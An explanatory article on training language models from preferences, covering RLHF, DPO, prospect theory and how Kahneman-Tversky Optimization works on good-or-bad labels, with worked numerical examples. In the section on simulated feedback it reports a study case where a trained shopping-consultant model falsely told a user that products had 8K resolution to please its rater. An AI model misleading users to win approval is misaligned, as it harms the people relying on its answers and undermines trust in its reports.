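# Training language models on good-or-bad labels, and whether the methods carry over to simulated feedback

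## From ranked pairs to good-or-bad labels

In preference training, developers adjust an already fluent language model so that people like its answers better. This usually relies on ranked pairs, where someone reads two answers to the same prompt (the user's question or instruction) and records which one is better. Since 2024, a family of training methods has needed only a binary label, a mark of good or bad on a single answer, which is what the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product provide. The best known is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses. These methods take most of their techniques from the older methods for pairs, so this section explains those first.

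### The policy and the model it starts from

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. The model is therefore a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. Training the policy on an answer means changing $\theta$ to make that answer more or less probable.

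A language model goes through two training stages before it learns from preferences. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that continues text fluently but often does not do what the user asked. Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of good example answers to a set of prompts. Developers keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy, which is the model they continue to train, starts out identical to this copy and moves away from it during training.

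OpenAI's InstructGPT models set the pattern for later work. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers at a time (a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs). Reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces answers and receives a numerical score for each, used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Although they were trained and worked from the same instructions, they agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons.

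### Turning comparisons into a score

Reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and a ranking does not supply one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

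The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore accounts for disagreement between labellers, who should split almost evenly when two answers have nearly equal rewards.

A reward model is a second network that estimates these hidden rewards. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the ranked pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores until the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

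The policy then trains against the reward model under a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log[\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)]$. It is zero when the policy and reference model are identical and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. Without it, the policy can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly, or produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

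This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works, but the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to generate fresh answers throughout training and keep four networks in memory. The method described next needs two.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning can go. Their method, DPO, starts from the penalised objective above and asks which policy, out of all possible distributions over answers, would maximise it. With a little rearranging, maximising the objective turns out to be the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where

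$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and since a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward.

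The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is too expensive to estimate. But it also runs backwards. Let $h(x,y)$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. This logarithm is the implied reward. When the policy is the optimal one, taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward gives

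$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\,h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\,\big]$$ An answer that the policy has made more probable than it was has a positive implied reward, and an answer it has made less probable has a negative one. At the optimum the true reward equals $\beta$ times the implied reward, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt, so the troublesome term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

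$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training averages this over the ranked pairs. The average has no explicit KL penalty; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, the constraint now enters through the reference model, which is part of $h$.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose a reader prefers summary A of a letter to summary B, and $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

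| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Implied reward | Times $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| B | −40 | −43 | −3 | −0.3 |

At the start of training, both implied rewards are 0, the predicted chance that the reader prefers A is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. In the state shown in the table, the gap is 0.5, the predicted chance is 62%, and the loss has fallen to 0.47. Each training step pushes the policy to make A more likely and B less likely, in proportion to $\sigma$ of the negative gap, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the table. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. A cruder version of the loss without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

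Now suppose the implied rewards were −2 and −7 instead. The gap, and therefore the loss, would be the same, but the preferred summary would be about seven times less probable than before training. The lost probability would have gone to other answers, which this pair gives no information about.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, against 57% for PPO. DPO has since been used beyond that scale. Lambert (2025), in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists open models trained with it, including Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and SmolLM 3 from Hugging Face.

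### What pairs cost and what products yield

DPO removes the reward model but still needs ranked pairs. A labeller has to read and compare two answers to each prompt, and the answers are often long and technical. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. He says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and typically delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, and that buyers should expect to discard much of the early data. The data also becomes less useful over time, because pairs work best when both answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls data collection a critical bottleneck of the whole approach.

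In a deployed chat product, by contrast, a user asks a question, gets one answer, and may rate it thumbs up or thumbs down. Some products do show two answers side by side, as ChatGPT has at times and the public comparison site Arena does by design, but this requires generating a second answer and asking someone who came for help to compare the two. According to Lambert, thumbs on a single answer are among the most common ways to collect feedback from models in use. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues for binary labels on the grounds that they are more abundant than ranked pairs, cheaper, and faster to collect. Abundance is the strongest of these reasons, because a user's click costs the developer almost nothing, while having a paid labeller read one answer instead of two saves perhaps half the reading.

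### What each kind of label carries

A binary label records whether an answer is good or bad, while a ranked pair records only which of two answers is better. If two answers to a question about a drug dose are both wrong but one is less dangerous, the less dangerous answer wins the comparison, and DPO trains the policy to favour it. Binary labels would mark both answers as bad. Similarly, one of two excellent answers has to lose the comparison, even though both would be labelled good.

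The value of knowing the level is less clear than the example suggests. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. By that standard, the level is unnecessary. But real training uses a few answers per prompt and stops short of the optimum, so a policy can do well on its pairs while good answers lose probability, as in the worked example. Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that two such reward functions can imply different values for the person who reads the answers, provided that person judges against a fixed standard. The level is therefore useful to anyone who cares about those values as well as which answers win comparisons.

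A ranked pair, for its part, holds the prompt fixed, and binary labels do not. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a deployed model that writes well and codes badly. Its thumbs-up data will consist mostly of writing prompts and its thumbs-down data mostly of coding prompts, so the labels mix up the quality of an answer with the kind of question that prompted it. (Their own method, BCO, includes a correction for this.)

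Differences in raters' strictness cause a similar problem. Suppose, for illustration, that a rater marks an answer good with probability $\sigma(r(x,y) - c)$, where $c$ is the rater's strictness. When that rater compares two answers, $c$ cancels out of the difference in their scores, just as the prompt-specific term cancelled out of DPO, but it still affects a binary label. A single thumbs-down is therefore not enough to tell a bad answer from a strict rater.

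Converting between the formats loses something in either direction. Researchers often split a ranked pair into one good label and one bad label, which assumes that the preferred answer was good and the other was bad, though the ranking shows only which was better. Ethayarajh and colleagues do this in most of their experiments and call the assumption naive. Building a ranked pair from labels requires a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and ordinary product logs seldom contain both.

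### When a model supplies the labels

In simulated feedback, a model stands in for a person and produces the labels, ratings or reactions. A statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), contrasts hh-rlhf, an early collection of human-labelled pairs, with UltraFeedback, a large AI-generated collection that offers broader and cheaper supervision. Lambert estimates that one AI judgment costs less than a cent. In some simulations, the model plays a role as well as grading. In *RLHS* (2025), a strong language model acted as the customer of an AI shopping consultant and chose between two consultations, which produced 11,000 preferences for each consulting task. In teaching, a model can play the student.

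Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. If that is right, synthetic data poses a different problem for methods that people developed on human data, and whether those methods transfer is three separate questions.

One question is whether a loss still trains well on simulated labels with the settings that worked on human ones. Even on the same data, the best settings can vary with the loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO. A simulated rater that is more consistent than people, or approves more often, could also change the best settings.

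Another question is whether a method that beats another on human labels also beats it on simulated ones. Rafailov and colleagues have indirect evidence, because they used the judgments to evaluate finished models, not to train them. They compared summaries from three systems with those of PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, the supervised model's 43%, and those of PPO at a poor setting 17%. GPT-4 ranked the three in the same order, at 54%, 32% and 12%, when its prompt asked for concision. With a plainer prompt, it preferred DPO's summaries only 47% of the time, so a few words in the prompt were enough to put PPO at its best setting slightly ahead of DPO.

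The last question is whether a model trained on simulated labels serves real people. This is hard to answer even with human labels, because paid labellers are not the users. Ouyang and colleagues got some reassurance from a separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, though both groups were contractors from the same vendors. But in *RLHS*, a consultant model trained on the simulated customer's immediate reactions told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the products on offer had it, when neither did. Simulation may not be the cause, because a human customer who rates the conversation before the purchase arrives could be fooled in the same way.

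## Prospect theory and the losses modelled on it

Prospect theory describes how people choose when the outcome is uncertain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed it from experiments on choices between sums of money. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization applies the theory's description of how good or bad an outcome feels to a language model's answers.

### Gains, losses and weights

Economists had mostly assumed that people maximise expected utility. On that view, a person attaches a utility to each possible level of wealth, multiplies it by the probability of that level and adds up the results. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed instead that people value gains and losses relative to a reference point, often what they already have, and multiply each value by a decision weight that can differ from the probability.

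Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised the theory and put numbers on it. If $z$ is the distance of an outcome from the reference point, positive for a gain and negative for a loss, their value function is

$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{for a gain} \\ -\lambda\,|z|^{\alpha} & \text{for a loss} \end{cases}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ sets the curvature. When it is below 1, each further dollar gained or lost counts for less, so the function is concave for gains and convex for losses. People with this value function are cautious when they stand to gain and willing to gamble when they stand to lose. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets loss aversion. With $\lambda = 2$, losing $100 hurts twice as much as winning $100 pleases.

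To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford complete three one-hour sessions at a computer. The screen showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer set of amounts then narrowed the range for the certainty equivalent, which is the sure sum a person finds as attractive as the gamble. Fitting the formula to each student gave a median $\alpha$ of 0.88, for both gains and losses, and a median $\lambda$ of 2.25.

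A few of the problems show why the theory needs a reference point. In one, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning a larger prize. The median student would accept the second gamble only if its prize rose to $112, so an extra $30 of loss required an extra $62 of gain. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, which kept the differences between them the same but removed the losses. The first gamble now paid $50 or $120, the lower payment in the second was $20, and an extra $29 on the higher payment was enough to make up for the $30 drop.

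For the decision weights, they used a second formula, applied to the probability $p$ of an outcome:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The median $\gamma$ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With $\gamma = 0.61$, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, and an 80% chance as about 61%. The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. Kahneman and Tversky had already suggested that overweighting small probabilities may help explain the appeal of both gambling and insurance.

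The 1979 version weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that someone would prefer a plainly worse gamble. The 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities instead. For example, a gamble might offer a 20% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $50. The chance of winning at least $100 is 20%, which gets a weight of 26%, and the chance of winning at least $50 is 80%, which gets a weight of 61%. The $100 prize therefore has a weight of 26%, more than its 20% probability, and the $50 prize has the difference, 35%, which is far less than its 60% probability.

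### A gamble in numbers

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) illustrates the theory with a gamble that pays $100 with 80% probability and costs $100 with 20% probability. Its expected value is $60. Under the median parameters, the value of the gain is $100^{0.88} = 57.5$ and the value of the loss is $-2.25 \times 57.5 = -129.5$. Multiplying each by its plain probability and adding the results gives 20.1. The sure gain with that same value is $20.1^{1/0.88}$, or about $30, so a person with this value function would swap the gamble for half its expected value.

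| | From the gain | From the loss | Total | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars and probabilities | +80 | −20 | 60 | $60 |
| Value function and probabilities | +46.0 | −25.9 | 20.1 | about $30 |
| Value function and decision weights | +35.0 | −33.3 | 1.7 | about $2 |

The last row uses the full theory, in which the 80% chance of winning counts as 61% and the 20% chance of losing as 26%. These decision weights remove almost all the value the gamble had under the value function alone. The exact figure means little, since lowering $\lambda$ from 2.25 to just 2 would raise it to about $7, but the drop shows how much of the predicted behaviour comes from the weights. The losses discussed below use only the value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out the weights on the grounds that people never see a language model's full distribution over answers, though *Humanline*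 later restores them.

### How well the theory describes people

The choice patterns reported in the 1979 paper have held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of its 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. Pooled across countries, the original result replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 contrasts, which are pairs of questions whose answers together reveal a departure from expected utility. However, 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

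The contrast that failed to replicate tested the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses. People were close to indifferent on both of its questions, so they had no clear preference to reverse. Across all countries and questions, the reflection effect replicated 73% of the time, while the other five effects replicated everywhere. This matters when choosing a value function because the reflection effect is part of the case for making it convex for losses.

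Loss aversion needs separate evidence, since these questions do not measure $\lambda$. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. A blog post, Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), compares this with two earlier meta-analyses that found lower values. One covered 17 studies of financial gambles and found 1.31; the other covered 33 studies of brand choice and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. In the gamble above, again without decision weights, the certainty equivalent rises from about $30 to $36 when $\lambda$ falls from 2.25 to 1.955, and to $49 when $\lambda$ falls to 1.31.

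Some researchers doubt that the coefficient measures an aversion to losses. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018) that the evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains. Many of the classic demonstrations offer people a trade or a gamble that they can turn down, so anyone who prefers to leave things as they are will look loss-averse. Four of Tversky and Kahneman's problems are open to this objection because the students were comparing a gamble with not gambling. In one of them, the median student wanted a $202 prize to offset an equal chance of losing $100. But when students compared a gamble that risked $20 with one that risked $50, they could not decline both, and the ratio was still about two to one.

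Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues replied to the sceptics in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), with five samples totalling 17,720 people. People who knew more about what they were choosing were less loss-averse, but people at every level of knowledge showed some loss aversion. This partly agrees with Gal and Rucker, who also wanted researchers to study when losses outweigh gains instead of assuming that they always do. The meta-analyses support an average coefficient above 1 for choices about money and consumer goods, but not a precise figure such as 2.25.

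People also differ widely from the average. In laboratory samples of students, roughly a quarter are gain-seeking, meaning gains move them more than losses do, and the share is substantially higher in the general population. All 25 of Tversky and Kahneman's students mostly avoided risk when a gain was likely and mostly sought it when a loss was likely. When a loss was unlikely, however, most played safe, but two chose the gamble 80% of the time. Individual answers were also noisy. Across students, the correlation between certainty equivalents for the same gamble in different sessions averaged only 0.55. A single curve with median parameters therefore describes few people closely, even for the money gambles it was fitted to.

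### From dollars to nats

A human-aware loss, or HALO, is a training loss with the form of a prospect-theory value function. Ethayarajh and colleagues replace the dollars in that function with an answer's implied reward $h(x,y)$, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. An answer at +1 nat is 2.7 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and an answer at −1 nat is 2.7 times less probable.

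| | Gamble for money | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dollars won or lost | Implied reward of an answer, in nats |
| Reference point | Often what the person already has | Average implied reward over some set of answers |
| Value function | Fitted to people's choices | Chosen by whoever designs the loss |
| Decision weights | Fitted to people's choices | Left out |

The derivation of DPO partly justifies this choice of outcome, since it ties the implied reward to the true reward at the optimum. The implied reward is still an odd stand-in for a feeling, because a reader sees the answer but doesn't know how probable it is under either model.

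A loss $f$ belongs to the family if it can take the form

$$f(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[a_{x,y}\; v\big(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim Q}[r_\theta(x,y')]\big)\Big] + C$$

The outer average is over the training examples. The term $r_\theta(x,y) = l(y)\,h(x,y)$ is the implied reward multiplied by a positive scaling factor $l(y)$, which is often a constant. The reference point is the average of $r_\theta$ over answers to the same prompt, drawn from a distribution $Q$. It is a number in nats, unlike the reference model, which is a network. Subtracting the reference point from $r_\theta(x,y)$ gives the gain or loss, which $v$ converts into value.

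The sign $a_{x,y}$ is either −1 or +1. Training minimises the loss, so a sign of −1, used for good answers, pushes the value of an answer up, and +1 pushes it down. The signs, the scaling factor, $v$ and the constant $C$ may depend on the data but not on either model. Only $Q$ may depend on the models.

The value function must never decrease and must be concave for gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not require it to be convex for losses, because Kahneman and Tversky found that a minority of people avoid risk there too. They also do not require loss aversion, although they list it among the salient qualities of a value function. A loss function can therefore be human-aware in their sense even if it treats gains and losses the same way.

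The definition gives a quick test of whether a loss is human-aware. If the policy and the reference model are the same network, every probability ratio is 1 and every implied reward is 0, so the reference point is 0 for any choice of $Q$. The loss is then the average of $a_{x,y}\,v(0)$ plus $C$, which does not depend on the network. A human-aware loss must therefore start training at the same value on the same data, whichever model a developer starts from.

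### Why DPO belongs to the family

DPO's loss compares two answers, while the definition values one answer against a reference point. The latest version of Ethayarajh and colleagues' paper, which revises the proofs, reconciles the two by treating the rejected answer as part of the prompt. Each ranked pair becomes a single example, with an extended prompt $\tilde{x} = (x, y_l)$ and the preferred answer $y_w$. The policy ignores the addition and assigns $y_w$ the same probability as before, but the reference point is now free to depend on $y_l$. The remaining terms are as follows:

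- The scaling factor is $l = \beta$, so the implied reward enters as $\beta h(x,y)$.
- $Q$ puts all its probability on the rejected answer, which makes the reference point $\beta h(x,y_l)$.
- The value function is $v(z) = \log\sigma(z)$, which always rises and is concave everywhere.
- The sign is −1 for every example, and $C = 0$.

Substituting these into the definition gives

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(x,y_w) - \beta h(x,y_l)\big)$$

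which is the DPO loss. In the earlier example of two summaries, the preferred one had a scaled implied reward of +0.2 and the rejected one −0.3. Relative to the rejected summary, the preferred one is a gain of 0.5. Its value is $\log\sigma(0.5) = -0.47$, and reversing the sign gives the loss of 0.47 found before. DPO also passes the quick test, because it starts at $\log 2$, about 0.69, with any model. (The published proof gives 0 here, a slip that does not affect the result, since $\log 2$ is a constant too.)

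DPO's value function only loosely resembles Tversky and Kahneman's. A loss of 1 on the scaled axis lowers the value from its level at the reference point 1.6 times as much as a gain of 1 raises it. The ratio is 3.7 for amounts of 3 and 1.05 for amounts of 0.1, so DPO has no fixed coefficient of loss aversion. The asymmetry nearly disappears close to the reference point, where Tversky and Kahneman's curve has a sharp kink. DPO's logarithmic curve is also concave for losses, so it matches the minority of people who avoid risk for both gains and losses.

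### Clipped PPO

PPO-Clip, the usual form of PPO, works token by token. For each token it computes an advantage $A$, which estimates how much better or worse things went with that token than expected, and a ratio $q$, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy of the previous step. The loss for one token is

$$-\min\big(qA,\ \text{clip}(q,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

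where clipping holds $q$ between two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good token by more than 20% earns nothing further, and neither does lowering the probability of a bad one by more than 20%.

To fit this loss to the definition, Ethayarajh and colleagues look at a single update and treat the advantages as fixed data. The previous policy serves as the reference model, so the implied reward of a token is $\log q$. The loss has no explicit reference point, so the reference point must be zero, and they choose $Q$ to give that value. The average of $\log q$ is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, over tokens drawn from the current policy, and minus a KL divergence over tokens drawn from the previous one. Some mixture of the two policies therefore gives an average of zero, and they use that mixture as $Q$. The value function is $\min(e^z, 1+\epsilon)$ for good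 tokens and $\max(e^z, 1-\epsilon)$ for bad ones, and multiplying it by $-A$ recovers the loss. The definition allows only −1 or +1 as a multiplier, but the size of the advantage can be moved into the value function.

PPO-Clip does not meet the concavity condition, so it does not qualify under the definition as stated. For good tokens, the curve between zero and the cap is $e^z$, which gets steeper as gains grow, and for bad tokens it keeps getting steeper without limit. The proof shows only that neither curve ever decreases, which places PPO-Clip in a looser family that requires just a non-decreasing value function. Clipping does produce something like diminishing sensitivity for good tokens, because all gains beyond the cap have the same value.

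### Two losses outside the family

Ethayarajh and colleagues name two alignment methods that are not human-aware, and later train models with them for comparison. In conditional fine-tuning, the developer adds a marker for good or bad to each training answer and trains the model to predict the text as usual. At use, the developer supplies the marker for good. The loss for an answer is $-\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$, with the marker included in the text. Written in terms of the implied reward, it is

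$$-\log\pi_\theta(y|x) = -\big[h(x,y) - (-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))\big]$$

A reference point has to be the same for every answer to a given prompt, but the term in its place, $-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, differs from one answer to the next. It could be constant only if the reference model assigned every answer the same probability.

Sequence Likelihood Calibration, or SLiC, trains on ranked pairs. Its main term is

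$$\max\Big(0,\ \delta - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

This term penalises the policy until the preferred answer is more probable than the rejected one by a margin $\delta$. A second term raises the probability of the reference model's own answers, to keep the policy from drifting. Both terms use the policy's probabilities directly, without dividing by the reference model's, so SLiC fails the quick test. In the summary example, the reference model gave the preferred summary a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −40. With a margin of 1, the main term starts at 3. It would start at 0 for a different starting model with the two log-probabilities swapped, whereas DPO's loss starts at 0.69 in both cases.

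Conditional fine-tuning falls only narrowly outside the family, however. Adding $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ to its loss leaves $-h(x,y)$, which fits the definition. The value function is a straight line, which counts as concave unless the definition demands strict concavity, and $Q$ is the same kind of mixture as in the PPO proof. The added term depends only on the frozen reference model, so it does not change while the policy trains. The two losses therefore have the same gradient at every step and produce the same model, although only the one with the added term is human-aware.

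## How Kahneman-Tversky Optimization works

DPO and PPO-Clip came out of reinforcement learning, and the human-aware form fits them only after some rearranging. Ethayarajh and colleagues built KTO in the opposite direction. They started from Tversky and Kahneman's value function and changed it until it could train a network on binary labels. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and a label, and the loss is

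$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(x,y) - z_0]\big) & \text{for a good answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h(x,y)]\big) & \text{for a bad answer} \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the implied reward in nats, $z_0$ is the reference point, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off on either side of $z_0$. The weight $\lambda_D$ applies to good (desirable) answers and $\lambda_U$ to bad (undesirable) ones, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two fits the example. Subtracting the value from $\lambda_y$ only keeps the loss from going negative. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the same formula.

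### One training step

Suppose a batch has four examples, with the default settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1. The trainer runs the policy and the reference model on each prompt with its own answer to compute that answer's implied reward.

The trainer then shifts the answers by one place, so that prompt 1 goes with answer 2, prompt 2 with answer 3, and so on round to prompt 4 with answer 1. It computes an implied reward for each of these mismatched pairs and averages them. That average, or zero if the average is negative, is the reference point for the whole batch. With invented numbers, the step looks like this:

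| Example | Label | Implied reward | Implied reward of the mismatched pair | Distance from reference point | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | +4 | +3 | +3 | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| 2 | bad | −6 | −1 | −7 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| 3 | good | −2 | +2 | −3 | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| 4 | bad | +3 | 0 | +2 | 0.450 | 0.550 |

The mismatched pairs average 1, so the reference point is 1. Answer 1 has an implied reward of 4, which is 3 nats above the reference point. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.3, the logistic function turns 0.3 into a value of 0.574, and the loss is $1 - 0.574 = 0.426$. If the rater had called the same answer bad, the value would be 0.426 and the loss 0.574.

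The average loss in the table is 0.47. It was 0.5 at the start of training, as it is for any starting model, so KTO passes the quick test for a human-aware loss.

Finally, the trainer changes the policy's parameters to reduce the loss, which makes answers 1 and 3 more probable and answers 2 and 4 less probable. The direction of the change depends only on the label, so training makes answer 1 more probable even though it is already above the reference point, and answer 2 less probable even though it is already below. The reference point in KTO affects only how strongly an example counts, whereas in prospect theory it determines whether an outcome is a gain or a loss.

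### Where the reference point comes from

DPO compares the preferred answer with a single rejected one. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume instead that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written. KTO's reference point is therefore the average implied reward over answers sampled from the policy, which equals the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model.

"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" gives an intuition for why the reference point should help. A policy could raise the implied reward of good answers crudely, for instance by making a cheerful opening more likely in every answer, good or bad. But this would also raise the KL divergence, which sets the reference point, so the good answers would be no further above it and the loss would not fall. To lower the loss, the policy has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad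 ones.

That account describes the loss better than the update, because the trainer treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes the gradient, for the sake of stability. Nothing in the update therefore pushes the KL divergence down. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which adapts KTO to models that do not write from left to right, handles $z_0$ the same way. The reference point still affects the update indirectly, by changing how much weight each example gets. If it rises from 0 to 5, a good answer with an implied reward of +10 gets about 20% more weight, and a bad answer at −10 gets about 24% less. When a policy has drifted far from the reference model, training therefore puts more weight on good examples and reduces the weight on bad ones sooner.

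Computing the true KL divergence would mean generating fresh answers from the policy at every step, which is slow. The mismatched pairs are a substitute that reuses text already in the batch:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{h(x_1,y_2) + h(x_2,y_3) + \dots + h(x_m,y_1)}{m}\Big)$$

where $m$ is the number of examples in the batch. The matched answers would be cheaper, since the trainer has already scored them, but they are poor stand-ins for typical output. Someone has often picked them as clear examples of good or bad, so their implied rewards tend to be extreme.

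The estimate is biased because the mismatched pairs are not a fair sample of the policy's answers. A policy would not answer a question about pasta with a paragraph about tax forms, for example. The mismatch also means the average can fall below zero, which a KL divergence cannot do. Clamping it at zero removes the impossible values and some of the noise, but raises the estimate on average. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend the bias with an analogy they do not test. They argue that people don't see a model's full range of answers either, and would give too much weight to the ones they had rated recently.

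Sources also differ on what the reference point is averaged over. In the KTO formula, each prompt has its own reference point, but the estimator produces one number for the whole batch. *MR-Align* (2025), which uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, defines it as an average over all the prompts in the dataset. The reference point never changes the direction of an update, which limits how much this difference matters.

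### Changes to the 1992 value function

Tversky and Kahneman's function raises gains and losses to the power 0.88. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that this exponent makes training numerically unstable. The slope of $z^{0.88}$ is $0.88\,z^{-0.12}$, which grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, and $z$ is zero for every example at the start of training. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization uses the logistic function instead, which has a finite slope everywhere and keeps the S-shape, concave for gains and convex for losses.

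The replacement is also bounded above and below, unlike the original. Under the 1992 function, doubling a gain from 30 to 60 raises its value by 84%. Under KTO with $\beta = 0.1$, moving a good answer from 30 to 60 nats above the reference point raises its value only from 0.953 to 0.998. The curvature now depends on $\beta$ instead of the exponent. A larger $\beta$ makes the curve level off sooner, which in prospect theory terms means more caution over gains and more risk-seeking over losses. In DPO, $\beta$ comes from the KL penalty in the original objective, while in KTO it is a free choice, although in practice it similarly limits how far the policy drifts.

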